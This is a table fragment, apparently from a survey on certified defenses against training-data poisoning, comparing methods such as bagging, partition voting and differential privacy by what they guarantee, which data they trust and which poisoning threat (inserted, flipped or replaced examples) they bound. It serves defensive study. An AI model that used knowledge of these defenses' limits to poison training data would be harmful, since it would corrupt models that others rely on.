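| 2017 loss bound | Average loss | The data used to calculate the bound | Inserted examples |
| Differential privacy | Average loss or most likely label | Any pretrained model | Changed examples or malicious users |
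| Label smoothing | Single prediction | All training inputs and any feature extractor | Flipped labels |
| Noise on training images | Single prediction | Labels and any pretrained model | Total size of the changes |
| Bagging | Single prediction, with a small chance of error | Any pretrained model | Inserted, deleted or replaced examples |
| Partition voting | Single prediction or generated text | Any pretrained model | Insertions plus deletions |
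| Partition voting for label flips | Single prediction | All training inputs | Flipped labels |
| AGT | Single prediction or average loss | Starting weights, including pretrained layers | Altered, deleted or replaced examples |
| Exact certification | Worst-case test error or training loss | Starting weights | Altered or replaced examples |
| Robustly reliable learning | Correctness of a single prediction | No data, but the true rule must belong to a known class | Share of replaced examples |
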